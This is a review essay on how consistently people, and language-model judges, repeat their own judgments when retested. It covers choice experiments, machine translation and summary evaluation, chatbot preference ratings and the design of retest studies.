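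This was the only one of eight WTP values in that study to change significantly, although the coefficients as a whole clearly differed between the surveys. The other changes were not significant partly because the WTP estimates were imprecise. For protecting red kites, a local bird of prey, the first estimate was €2.76 a month with a 95% confidence interval from €1.58 to €3.95, so the fall to €2.03 was not significant. The apple study's estimates were also imprecise. It had 25 participants, and a rise in estimated WTP for red apples from 41 to 74 kroner was far from significant.

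The Swiss results showed the opposite pattern. Among the 304 people who answered the first retest, the coefficients did not change detectably over six months (p = 0.98), but the WTP estimate for a nationwide programme rose by a third, from 106 to 141 francs a year. Among the 131 of them who also answered the third survey, the estimate fell by a quarter over the same six months, from 103 to 77 francs. There is no obvious reason for tastes to have moved in opposite directions in these two groups. More likely, the WTP estimates are sensitive to who is in the sample and how the model fits.

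Brouwer and colleagues conclude that willingness to pay (WTP) based on choices was unstable over the two years, while WTP stated in answer to an open-ended question was stable. The two results differ more in statistical significance than in size. Choice-based WTP fell by 15%, from 103 to 87 francs, and the open-ended average fell by 18%, from 103 to 84. Only 69 people contributed to the open-ended comparison, so a fall of that size could fail to reach statistical significance.

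The open-ended answers also depended on the cards that came before them. People stated higher amounts if the option they had chosen on the last card was more expensive. In the third survey, people who got the open-ended question before the cards offered 157 francs on average, compared with 95 for those who got it afterwards. Since each person saw the same cards in the same order every time, the cards may have helped keep the open-ended amounts steady.

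### What predicts a repeated choice?

People's confidence in a choice predicts fairly well whether they will repeat it. Brouwer and colleagues asked people after each card how certain they were, from 0 to 10, and higher ratings predicted a repeated choice in all three pairings of the surveys. Matthews and colleagues also found more consistent rankings among people who said they were sure of their choices. Mørkbak and Olsen found no link, but they had few participants and asked about certainty only after the whole experiment.

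Matthews and colleagues also found no significant change in these confident respondents' tastes after allowing for differences in error variance and price sensitivity. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because only 180 of the 387 respondents were in this group. Their average willingness to pay for a sea wall still fell from 78 to 47 to 16 New Zealand dollars.

People also repeat a choice more often when one option is clearly better for them. In the apple study, the gap in estimated value between the chosen bag and the next best was the strongest predictor of whether people repeated their choice. The Swiss study instead measured how much the options' attributes differed, which predicted consistency after six months but not after two years, perhaps because tastes had by then shifted enough to reverse even some clear choices.

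*Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* (2015) reports a study of food technologies with a retest after six months. The two significant predictors of consistency were the task's entropy, a measure of complexity that is highest when all the options are equally likely to be chosen, and the respondent's cognitive ability, measured within the survey. In New Zealand, more educated people were likewise more consistent.

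In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues made the task easier and choices more consistent by giving the options on a card some attributes in common, which left fewer differences to weigh.

The time people take is harder to interpret. Mørkbak and Olsen found that people who took longer over the retest repeated fewer choices, though the effect was only marginally significant. Eye tracking in the artichoke experiment showed that when participants repeated a choice, they had looked longer at the product they chose than at the others, but when they changed it, they had looked at each product for about the same time. Looking at the products equally could mean that they were close in value, or that the person wasn't looking for anything in particular.

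Evidence that people become more consistent with practice is mixed. Brouwer and colleagues cite an experiment by Brown and co-authors (2008) in which inconsistency started at 15% and halved after 30 choices. Liebe and colleagues found 14% lower error variance in their retest, which they interpret as a small learning effect. But the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Allowing for it improved their model's log-likelihood by only 0.18, when significance required about 1.92. These results, along with the lack of improvement in New Zealand, suggest that practice helps within a long session but that little of the benefit lasts for months.

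Changes in people's lives barely predicted how consistently they chose. A financial crisis occurred between the two German surveys, and 25% of respondents said their finances had changed, but these people were no less consistent than the rest. Changes in income, work or household made no detectable difference in New Zealand either, although up to a third of the answers to those questions were missing.

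### The people who come back

All these retest rates describe people who agreed to take the survey again. The food-technology study found that those who returned had already been more consistent in the first survey than those who didn't. Retest rates that aren't adjusted for this overstate how consistent the population is.

The bias could be large when few people return. Suppose 30% of a sample returns and repeats 63% of its choices, but the other 70% would have repeated only 50%. The rate for the whole sample would then be about 54%.

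Comparing the age or income of the two groups, as Liebe and colleagues did, can't rule this out, because people of the same age and income may differ in how carefully they answer. Matthews and colleagues came closer by finding that consistency in the first retest didn't predict who took part in the second. But everyone in that comparison had already come back once, so it leaves out the 48% of the original sample who never took the first retest. Repeating a card within the first survey would cover them too, because researchers could then compare the consistency of people who return with that of people who don't.

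## How consistent were judges of translations and summaries with themselves?

Machine translation researchers also hid repeated items among ordinary ones, years before most other people who collect judgments of text. Since 2006, teams have entered translation systems in an annual competition, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT, now a conference), whose official results have come from human judges. The results are in doubt if the judges contradict themselves, so the organisers repeated items and published how often judges gave the same answer again.

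These figures also led WMT to change how its judges worked. At first, judges scored each translation's fluency and its faithfulness to the original on five-point scales. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMT replaced the scores with rankings so that annotators would agree more with each other and with their own earlier answers.

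### Ranking five translations

In 2010, annotators saw a sentence, a human reference translation and five candidate translations. They ranked the candidates from best to worst, with ties allowed, and each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons. In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) analysed the results for eight language pairs using kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Annotators' kappa with themselves ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, with a mean of 0.654. The mean kappa between different annotators was 0.494.

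The gap between annotators' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other was much wider for some language pairs than for others. For French to English, self-agreement was 0.722 and agreement between annotators was 0.452, so these annotators seem to have had fairly steady but different standards. For English to Spanish, the figures were 0.696 and 0.594.

All these kappas depend on how much agreement is assumed to occur by chance. The organisers treated "A is better", "B is better" and "tie" as equally likely, which makes chance agreement one third. Bojar and colleagues objected that someone choosing among the five rank labels at random would tie two translations only a fifth of the time. They preferred to use the actual share of ties, which was 16.8%. If the remaining comparisons split evenly between A and B, chance agreement is 0.168² + 0.416² + 0.416² = 0.374.

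| Assumption about ties | Chance agreement | Kappa, same annotator | Kappa, different annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of comparisons | 0.333 | 0.633 | 0.487 |
| One fifth (random clicking) | 0.360 | 0.618 | 0.466 |
| 16.8% (actual share) | 0.374 | 0.609 | 0.454 |

The dispute makes little difference to the overall result. Self-agreement falls only from 0.633 to 0.609, and annotators repeated about 76% of their comparisons whichever kappa one prefers. (The 0.633 pools all comparisons, while 0.654 is the average across language pairs.)

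Chance agreement matters more when assessing individual annotators. Someone who calls most pairs a tie will repeat many answers by chance, so they will have a lower kappa than someone who repeats answers at the same rate but seldom uses ties.

Easy comparisons also raised the figures. The organisers included the reference translation among the candidates to catch annotators who clicked at random, and annotators ranked it equal to or better than the other translation about 96% of the time. Without these comparisons, self-agreement falls from 0.609 to 0.575, and agreement between annotators from 0.454 to 0.403.

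Annotators agreed with each other less on longer sentences. With the reference translation left out, their agreement was reasonably high only for sentences of up to ten words, while the median sentence had 20. Bojar and colleagues therefore suggested showing fewer translations at once or splitting long sentences. Self-agreement need not fall as fast with length, since each person can judge long sentences consistently even if different annotators care about different flaws.

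In one case, two systems translated "It's not completely ideal" into exactly the same Czech sentence. An annotator ranked one copy second and the other fifth, and on another occasion ranked them fifth and fourth. The annotator probably didn't notice that the sentences were identical, since an annotator who was indifferent between them could have recorded a tie.

Self-agreement doesn't seem to have improved much in the following years. In *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, Lommel, Popović and Burchardt report that the highest self-agreement in the 2013 evaluation was 0.65. That figure may be rough, because they also give 0.40 as the highest agreement between annotators, while their table shows 0.46 for one language pair.

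### Scoring translations and marking errors

In 2017, WMT replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which people score a translation from 0 to 100. The best-known evidence on how well such scores replicate comes from *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2015), in which crowdworkers scored the same 280 Spanish-to-English translations in two separate rounds. With one score per translation in each round, the rounds correlated at 0.41. This figure doesn't measure self-agreement, because the scores came from a pool of workers and so reflect differences between workers as well as each worker's inconsistency.

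More recent methods ask annotators to mark errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professionals mark each stretch of text that contains an error, classify the error and grade it as major or minor. A formula then converts the marks into a score. Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the classification and asks annotators for a score from 0 to 100 after marking the errors. An early MQM trial by Lommel and co-authors reported only agreement between annotators, with a mean kappa of 0.30.

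Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (*Error Span Annotation*, 2024) measured self-agreement under both methods by asking annotators to annotate the same English-to-German documents again after two months. The table gives two correlations between the scores, one of which (Kendall's) uses only the order of the scores. It also shows how often annotators marked at least one error in a passage where they or someone else had already marked one.

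| | ESA, same annotator | ESA, different annotators | MQM, same annotator | MQM, different annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Marked an error again | 70% | 67% | 62% | 40% |

Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA did better than MQM on every measure, but ESA's Kendall correlation for the same annotator is lower than MQM's. Three of the four correlations are also lower for the same annotator than for different ones, which is more surprising because people's own standards should help them match their earlier scores. Something else probably differed between the comparisons, such as how carefully people worked the second time, so these data can't show how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from lasting differences in their standards.

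When annotators repeated the task under MQM, only 29% of their marks overlapped with their earlier ones, and only 12% also had the same category and severity. Overlap with a different group of annotators was higher, at 50%, but that group had marked more than six times as many errors, which made overlaps more likely.

Missed errors may explain much of this. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional annotators to revise error marks they had made earlier, without telling them whose marks they were. The annotators left 81% of the marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 83% for English to German, and deleted only 10–11%. But they also added new marks equal to 30% and 41% of the original number, respectively.

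Suppose an annotator spots each error with probability $p$ on every pass. The first pass finds a share $p$ of the errors, and the second finds $p(1-p)$ more, so the ratio of new marks to old ones is $1-p$. Additions of 30% and 41% would then mean that annotators spot 59–70% of errors on a single pass.

The high share of unchanged marks is weaker evidence of consistency because the annotators could see the old marks. They also left unchanged 13% and 25% of the fake errors that the researchers had planted, so they probably kept some of their own marks just because they were already there.

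Annotators seem to mark errors more consistently when they see translations side by side. Song and colleagues found that when two systems made the same error, annotators who saw one translation at a time marked it the same way in both translations 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. With two translations side by side, the rates rose to 68% and 79%.

Consistency also rose, to 47% and 64%, between translations that had not been shown on the same screen. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened annotators' standards in general. But the same annotators had marked these translations one at a time the year before, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

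In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested side-by-side scoring with duplicated translations from English to Japanese. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same annotator's scores for identical translations differed by 5.5 to 14.1 points on average, depending on the set-up. Different annotators' scores differed by 13.4 to 20.0 points. Annotators could return to earlier screens and revise their scores, which may have reduced the differences between their own scores.

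Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which gave the smallest difference between annotators in their main experiment, 17.0 points. It didn't make individual annotators more consistent with themselves, though. The same annotator's scores differed by 10.5 points with three translations on the screen, 9.7 with one and 8.4 with four, and the gaps between these three figures are within the margins of error.

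The main translation competition has moved away from reporting self-agreement. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement only between annotators, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.96 across language pairs. The organisers collected two annotations of each passage and dropped their planted quality checks as costly and unreliable. In place of those checks, every annotator for a language completes the same control task, only once.

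*In the Blind* (2026), which checks a method for building reference translations, reports more than one round of annotation for 19% of the translated passages. It averages the rounds, so it doesn't show how much they differed or whether the same person did them all.

### Identical summaries by accident

Evaluations of computer-written summaries at the Text Analysis Conference, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included an unplanned retest. Teams could enter two versions of a system, and the two versions sometimes wrote identical summaries. One assessor scored all the summaries on a topic in random order, so the identical ones were usually mixed in with 40 to 50 others. *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation* (Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues, 2012) found between 230 and 430 such pairs a year.

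They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but counts large differences between scores more heavily than small ones. The table summarises the results for seven assessors in 2011, each with about 60 pairs.

| Type of score | Least consistent assessor | Median | Most consistent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Responsiveness (how well the summary meets the request) | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
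| Pyramid (how much important content it contains) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

For a Pyramid score, the assessor marks which pieces of information a summary contains, and the score is the sum of their weights. Pyramid scores are highly consistent partly because an assessor can mark different pieces in two identical summaries and still reach a similar total.

Consistency varied much more between assessors than between readability and responsiveness scores. Owczarzak and colleagues conclude that readability is vaguer than responsiveness because its alphas are lower overall, but the evidence for this is thin. The mean alpha is slightly lower for readability (0.73 against 0.76), but the median is higher, and the least consistent assessor was scoring responsiveness.

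Assessors in an earlier evaluation, from 2001, were similarly inconsistent in scoring sentences. They compared each system's summary with a human one and graded how fully the system's sentences covered each point. Many systems copied sentences from the source documents, so the same sentence often appeared in several summaries. Lin and Hovy (2002), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, found multiple scores for the same material in 18% of 5,921 judgments on summaries of single documents and 7.6% of 6,963 judgments on summaries of several documents. Three different scores occurred in 2.4% and 0.4% of cases, respectively.

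The percentages that Lin and Hovy call "test-retest errors" are shares of all judgments, including any on sentences that came up only once, so the rate among repeated sentences could be higher. Single-document summaries may have the higher figure only because systems copied the same sentences more often, which gave assessors more chances to contradict themselves.

### When rankings of systems survive

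The ESA study shows that rankings of systems can be consistent even when individual scores are not. Annotators' scores had a correlation of at most 0.40 with the scores they gave two months earlier, but each method put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's own MQM evaluation.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, found the same pattern between different groups of annotators. In one set of English-to-German data, two groups reached 96% agreement on the order of systems but 59% on the order of translations of the same passage. The two measures treat ties and uncertainty differently, so the gap is only approximate.

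This is possible because inconsistencies largely cancel out over many judgments, as they do in average willingness to pay. Suppose system A is slightly better than B, so that a judge prefers A's translation with probability 0.55 each time, independently. The judge would repeat a choice only 50.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But A would be ahead about 82% of the time after 100 sentences, and more than 99.9% of the time after 1,000.

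Averaging several scores also makes the score of a single translation more reliable. If single scores from two rounds correlate at $r$, and their deviations are independent, averages of $N$ scores should correlate at

$$r_N = \frac{Nr}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

Graham and colleagues' results follow this formula closely.

| Scores per translation in each round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
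| Correlation found | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Correlation predicted from 0.41 | – | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

These averages combined different people, so they cancelled lasting differences in taste as well as momentary inconsistency. Asking one person 15 times would cancel only the inconsistency, and the average would still reflect that person's standards.

Averaging works less well when systems have similar scores. In the *Contrastive ESA* experiment, the same annotator's scores differed by 9.7 points. If the deviations are normal and each system's average is based on 97 scores, this inconsistency alone would shift the gap between two averages by up to 2.4 points in 95% of repeats. The two best systems were 0.3 points apart when annotators saw one translation at a time, and they swapped places when annotators saw two. The two worst systems were 8.4 points apart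 and kept their places in every set-up.

Lin and Hovy recalculated each system's result on the 2001 summaries using the highest and lowest of any conflicting scores. Here too, systems changed places only within groups of similar quality. Lin and Hovy count 162 possible rankings of the 16 entries, which include human summaries and simple baselines, but that is the product of the group sizes. If entries can appear in any order within their groups, there are 2! × 3! × 3! × 3! × 3! = 2,592 rankings.

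When two translation systems are close in quality, there may also be no ranking that everyone would accept. Bojar and colleagues had six people compare two English-to-Czech systems on the same 63 sentences. One system won 125 comparisons and the other 118, and three people favoured each. Having the same six people repeat the comparisons would measure their preferences more precisely, but wouldn't make them agree.

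The effect of an inconsistent assessor also depends on how organisers assign the work. In the summary evaluations, each assessor scored every system on a topic, so an erratic assessor added noise to all the systems' scores instead of favouring one. If a lenient assessor had scored only one team's summaries, that team would have had an advantage that scoring more summaries could not remove. Owczarzak and colleagues removed the topics of the one or two least consistent assessors and got rankings that correlated with the original at 0.94 or more. This is reassuring, but some of the similarity is to be expected, because the rankings still shared the scores of at least five of the seven assessors.

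Averaging over many items also doesn't help when researchers need the right answer for each one. In the 2013 WMT data, judges had compared the same two translations of one Czech sentence 12 times. They preferred the first translation in four comparisons and the second in two, and rated the other six as ties. An automatic metric can't agree with both sets of preferences, and Graham and colleagues calculated that such contradictions limited a metric's best possible score to between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the language pair, instead of 1.

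Owczarzak and colleagues found a similar effect for ROUGE-2, an automatic measure of how many word pairs a summary shares with human-written ones. Removing the least consistent assessor's topics raised ROUGE-2's average correlation with Pyramid scores from 0.77 to 0.83 for individual summaries, but only from 0.954 to 0.961 for whole systems.

They also retrained CLASSY, a program that learns to predict human scores, after removing the topics judged by the least consistent assessors. Its correlations with human scores rose in 12 of 20 comparisons, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Removing these topics also left less training data, which may have offset some of the benefit of more consistent scores.

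## How consistent are people who rate language-model answers?

Self-agreement can't be measured in datasets where each annotator labels each pair only once. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report that existing benchmarks for generated text lack data on human self-agreement. There are a few exceptions, some of them accidental.

Even projects with elaborate quality control tend not to measure whether raters agree with themselves. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* had 16 experts compare research reports. They first had to match at least 80% of the researchers' own labels on 20 practice pairs. Later, 5% of each batch consisted of pairs with known labels, and the researchers reviewed any batch in which kappa between the experts fell below 0.4. An expert could pass all these checks and still judge every close pair differently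 a week later. The pairs with known labels came from the practice set, so the experts probably judged some of them twice. But they had discussed the practice round with the lead annotator, so even those repeats would be weak evidence of how stable their own preferences were.

In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people chose which actions they would like a robot to take in 1,800 scenes, from lists of five that a language model had helped write. By design, each person answered 20 of the scenes twice without being told. The researchers calculated the share of yes-or-no decisions about individual actions that stayed the same, and gave more consistent people more weight in the benchmark's overall score.

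These weights reduce the influence of inconsistent people less than they seem to. People ticked 2.24 of the five actions on average. Someone who ticked at random at that rate would make the same decision both times in about 51% of cases (0.448² + 0.552²), and would still count about half as much as a perfectly consistent person. Subtracting chance agreement first, as kappa does, would bring this person's weight close to zero.

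### Ten people after three days

The clearest figure for preferences between chatbot answers comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 57% to 79%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person contributed several comparisons and some people may be much more consistent than others.

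When people had called one answer "much better", they chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The 15-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 37 points (p ≈ 0.17), so these data are compatible with no difference. The researchers nevertheless cited the lower figure as their reason for testing models only on the strong preferences.

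Weak preferences may well be less stable, since people in choice experiments also repeat a choice more often when one option is clearly better for them. But part of the difference in consistency could come from the five-point scale, which had "about the same" in the middle. A person who moves one point towards the middle from "much better" still prefers the same answer, while one who does so from "slightly better" ends up at a tie, which counts as a failure to repeat. Weak preferences would therefore look less consistent even if everyone's answers moved by the same amount.

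The middle option also lowers the agreement expected by chance below 50%. All 75 comparisons started with a preference for one side, but people could answer "about the same" (a tie) the second time. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone who chose ties at that rate and otherwise picked a side at random would return to the original side 41% of the time. Against that baseline, the 68% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.46, rather than 0.36 if nobody chose a tie.

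In some ways this was an easy test. Participants had asked the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted to find out. A language model had also screened 100 pairs per person and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences caused by memory. But large differences in content don't necessarily make one answer better. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other one 42% of the time.

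### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a request, without seeing a model's answer.

To find pairs of similar prompts, the researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM but lowered the threshold to 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

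Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores, and they take a larger change as a sign of more than ordinary noise. But if the changes are normally distributed around zero, 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however small that standard deviation is. Rates of 20% and 36% are about what such a threshold would produce from ordinary noise. The size of the changes in points is more informative than the share that exceed the threshold.

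Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, and in 44 of those the replies came from the same model. In the 71 pairs with different replies, people may simply have liked one reply better.

The scores in the 44 closest matches differed by 35 points on average. One person wrote "Hello" on three occasions and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100, which makes three pairs. Another scored the same accurate answer about burying a geocache at both 89 and 15. Such scores are hard to explain by a stable preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues attribute most of the 44 cases to people who had no real preference.

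These cases don't give a rate of self-agreement, because the researchers selected them for having different scores. They are also unusual, because a person is most likely to get the same reply to the same message by chance when both are short and formulaic. Of the 44 cases, 18 were greetings, thanks or similar small talk. The researchers also ignored the rest of the conversation when matching exchanges. One person scored the reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" at 100 and at 50, perhaps because the advice had been better the first time.

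### Why the typical PRISM annotator looks so inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency rate for each person. The median in PRISM was 56.4%, nearly three times the pooled rate of 19.9%.

The pooled rate of inconsistency can differ from the median person's rate because it gives more weight to people with more pairs. Suppose one person has 80 pairs and is inconsistent on 10% of them, while two others have 10 pairs each and are inconsistent on 60%. The pooled rate is 20% (20 of 100 pairs), but the median person's rate is 60%.

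But the two figures more likely come from different sets of pairs. In a robustness check with the same similarity requirement of 0.9, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 pairs in PRISM instead of 683. The pooled rate there is 54.9%, close to the median of 56.4%. People in PRISM often scored several models' replies to the same message, so the larger set probably contains many pairs of different replies, which should get different scores if one is better. The 56.4% is therefore poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that the typical annotator gives conflicting scores on more than half of similar prompts.

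### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from 100 people but only seven pairs of requests. One researcher decided that three of the pairs were the same request in different words, and that in each of the other four, one request was more harmful than the other. In one of those four, the first request was about how a school records grades, and the second was more broadly about pupils' personal details.

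In 106 of the 392 comparisons on those four pairs, people scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected. The overall inconsistency rate of 35.7% includes these comparisons. Treating them as consistent would lower it to about 20%.

The three reworded pairs are a better test. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%, but the pairs varied a lot:

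| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |

The average for the reactor fell by 15 points between the two versions, probably because many people saw a real difference between them. The first version asked how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", which sounds more like sabotage than the second version's plan to maximise power output. The app requests are stronger evidence of inconsistency, because their averages were almost equal but more than a fifth of people changed their scores by over 30 points, some up and some down. Nearly everyone considered the questions about Goldman Sachs harmless, which left little room for scores to change.

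### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This result doesn't rest on repeated items, or even on the similar pairs. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

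$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the person's scores}}$$

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who always rates a question about preventing self-harm 10 and a request for self-harm methods 90 would be perfectly consistent in a retest but still get a high ratio, while someone who rates every prompt on the theme 100 without reading it would get a ratio of zero. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio, and differences between people for only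 about a tenth. The ratio may therefore depend more on how varied the prompts in a theme are than on how consistent a person is.

For the filtering test, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the half of annotators with lower ratios changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the half with higher ratios changed it on 11.

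People with lower ratios also scored prompts 13 points higher on average, so relying on them predictably moves borderline prompts across the threshold. The test shows that the choice of annotators matters when only five people vote, but not that the stricter half is more reliable. Checking that would require asking both halves the same questions again.

The figures from these studies therefore measure quite different things:

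| Figure | What people judged more than once |
|---|---|
| 68% on the same side (memory study) | The same question and the same two answers |
| Greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 (PRISM) | The same message and the same reply |
| 19.9% inconsistent (PRISM) | The same or a very similar message, often with a different reply |
| 35.7% inconsistent (PluriHarms) | Similar requests, never identical |
| 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped (PluriHarms) | Nothing, since the filter uses variation within themes |

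### What makes a judgment easier to repeat?

People were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where no repeated similarity rating changed by more than one point. Eight annotators each rated three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. With so few repeats, the true rate of larger changes could still be as high as about 12%.

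Several features of the task probably helped annotators score consistently. The instructions defined all five points on the scale and included three worked examples. Annotators didn't have to decide which answer was better, so they didn't need to weigh, say, accuracy against warmth. They also repeated the ratings in the same session, so they may have remembered their first scores.

Large differences in quality between answers should also help people rate consistently. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers by a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967. Nobody scored an answer twice, but people whose own scores varied a lot at random couldn't agree this closely. If their errors are independent, the correlation between two people can be no higher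 than the geometric mean of their reliabilities, so the typical reliability must have been about 0.97 or more. Agreement this high is unusual for open-ended answers. One plausible reason for it is that such a small model sometimes answers sensibly and often fails in obvious ways.

The research-report study, by contrast, kept only the two best reports for each question because its researchers wanted difficult comparisons to train on, and two experts agreed only 71.4% of the time. A self-agreement rate for "human preferences" thus depends heavily on how researchers choose the pairs. A rate from easy pairs would be a poor guide to how reliable the labels are on close ones.

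A person's consistency also depends on the kind of judgment, even when the text and the delay stay the same. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return", then repeated the task twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions, although the expert had devised the categories. This was one person who wasn't rating model outputs, but an annotator could likewise be more consistent in spotting an answer's flaws than in deciding how much they matter.

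### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace human annotators with language models, whose judgments are easy to repeat. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models from 2024 and 2025 compare chatbot conversations three times each, with the same prompt and settings. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 for the three models. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

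Much of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between a judge's runs to the temperature the researchers chose. At temperature zero, single scores from the cheaper judges had reliabilities of 0.90 to 1.00.

A developer can make a model judge give the same verdict each time without making it more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling on a task of spotting factual errors in summaries, each model's accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average run with sampling. Taking the majority verdict of three runs with sampling raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, because some errors differed between runs and cancelled out.

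Repeating a rating can't cancel an error that a judge makes every time. Tiwari ran two small models three times on the GPT-2 answers, and the models gave the same score in all three runs for 97% and 92% of answers. But their scores correlated with the human averages at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were too high by 23 and 10 points out of 100. In the essay study, there was only one set of essays out of four where the best judge came closer to human scores than two trained human raters came to each other.

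A judge can also be consistent because it misses differences that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether judges kept their verdict when only surface features such as length or format changed, and whether they responded when the quality being judged changed. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first measure scored only 0.319 on the second.

For personal preferences, the relevant standard is what the user wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model that judged pairs of answers predicted 59.6% of users' strong preferences. The automatic judges in that study also chose the personalised answer substantially more often than users did, and repeated runs would not remove this bias.

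## How should a retest study be designed, and what can spoil it?

The retests described so far differ in how long the researchers waited, which items they repeated and who came back. Each choice can raise or lower the agreement rate, and annotation projects have no agreed rules for them. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on such projects. Very few had measured test-retest reliability, and one asked whether that meant checking over your own work.

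Health researchers have clearer conventions. According to *Test–retest reliability and measurement error of the WHO-5 Well-being Index*, a study of people with diabetes, the COSMIN checklist for such studies asks for stable patients, a suitable interval and similar conditions on both occasions. The diabetes study assumed its participants were stable because the gap was short, a median of five days, and didn't check whether anyone's health had changed. Asking in the second round whether anything relevant has changed would be an easy check.

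### How long should the gap be?

If the gap between test and retest is too short, people can repeat their answers from memory, which inflates agreement. If it is too long, their preferences may have changed, which lowers agreement even if they reported them correctly both times. Most studies of health questionnaires wait between two days and two weeks, according to *Quality of Life in Caregivers of Children and Adolescents*. In language technology, *Consistency is Key* found that 15 of the 56 papers reporting self-agreement didn't give enough information to work out how long the gap was. Most of the others repeated items in the same session.

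Waiting a little longer within a session may not reduce memory effects. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they gave about 20 minutes earlier. They found that 60% could, and estimated that 17% did so from memory. Neither a longer gap within the survey nor a task meant to interfere with memory made a difference. If 17% of repeated answers come from memory and the rest match 76% of the time, the observed agreement will be 80%.

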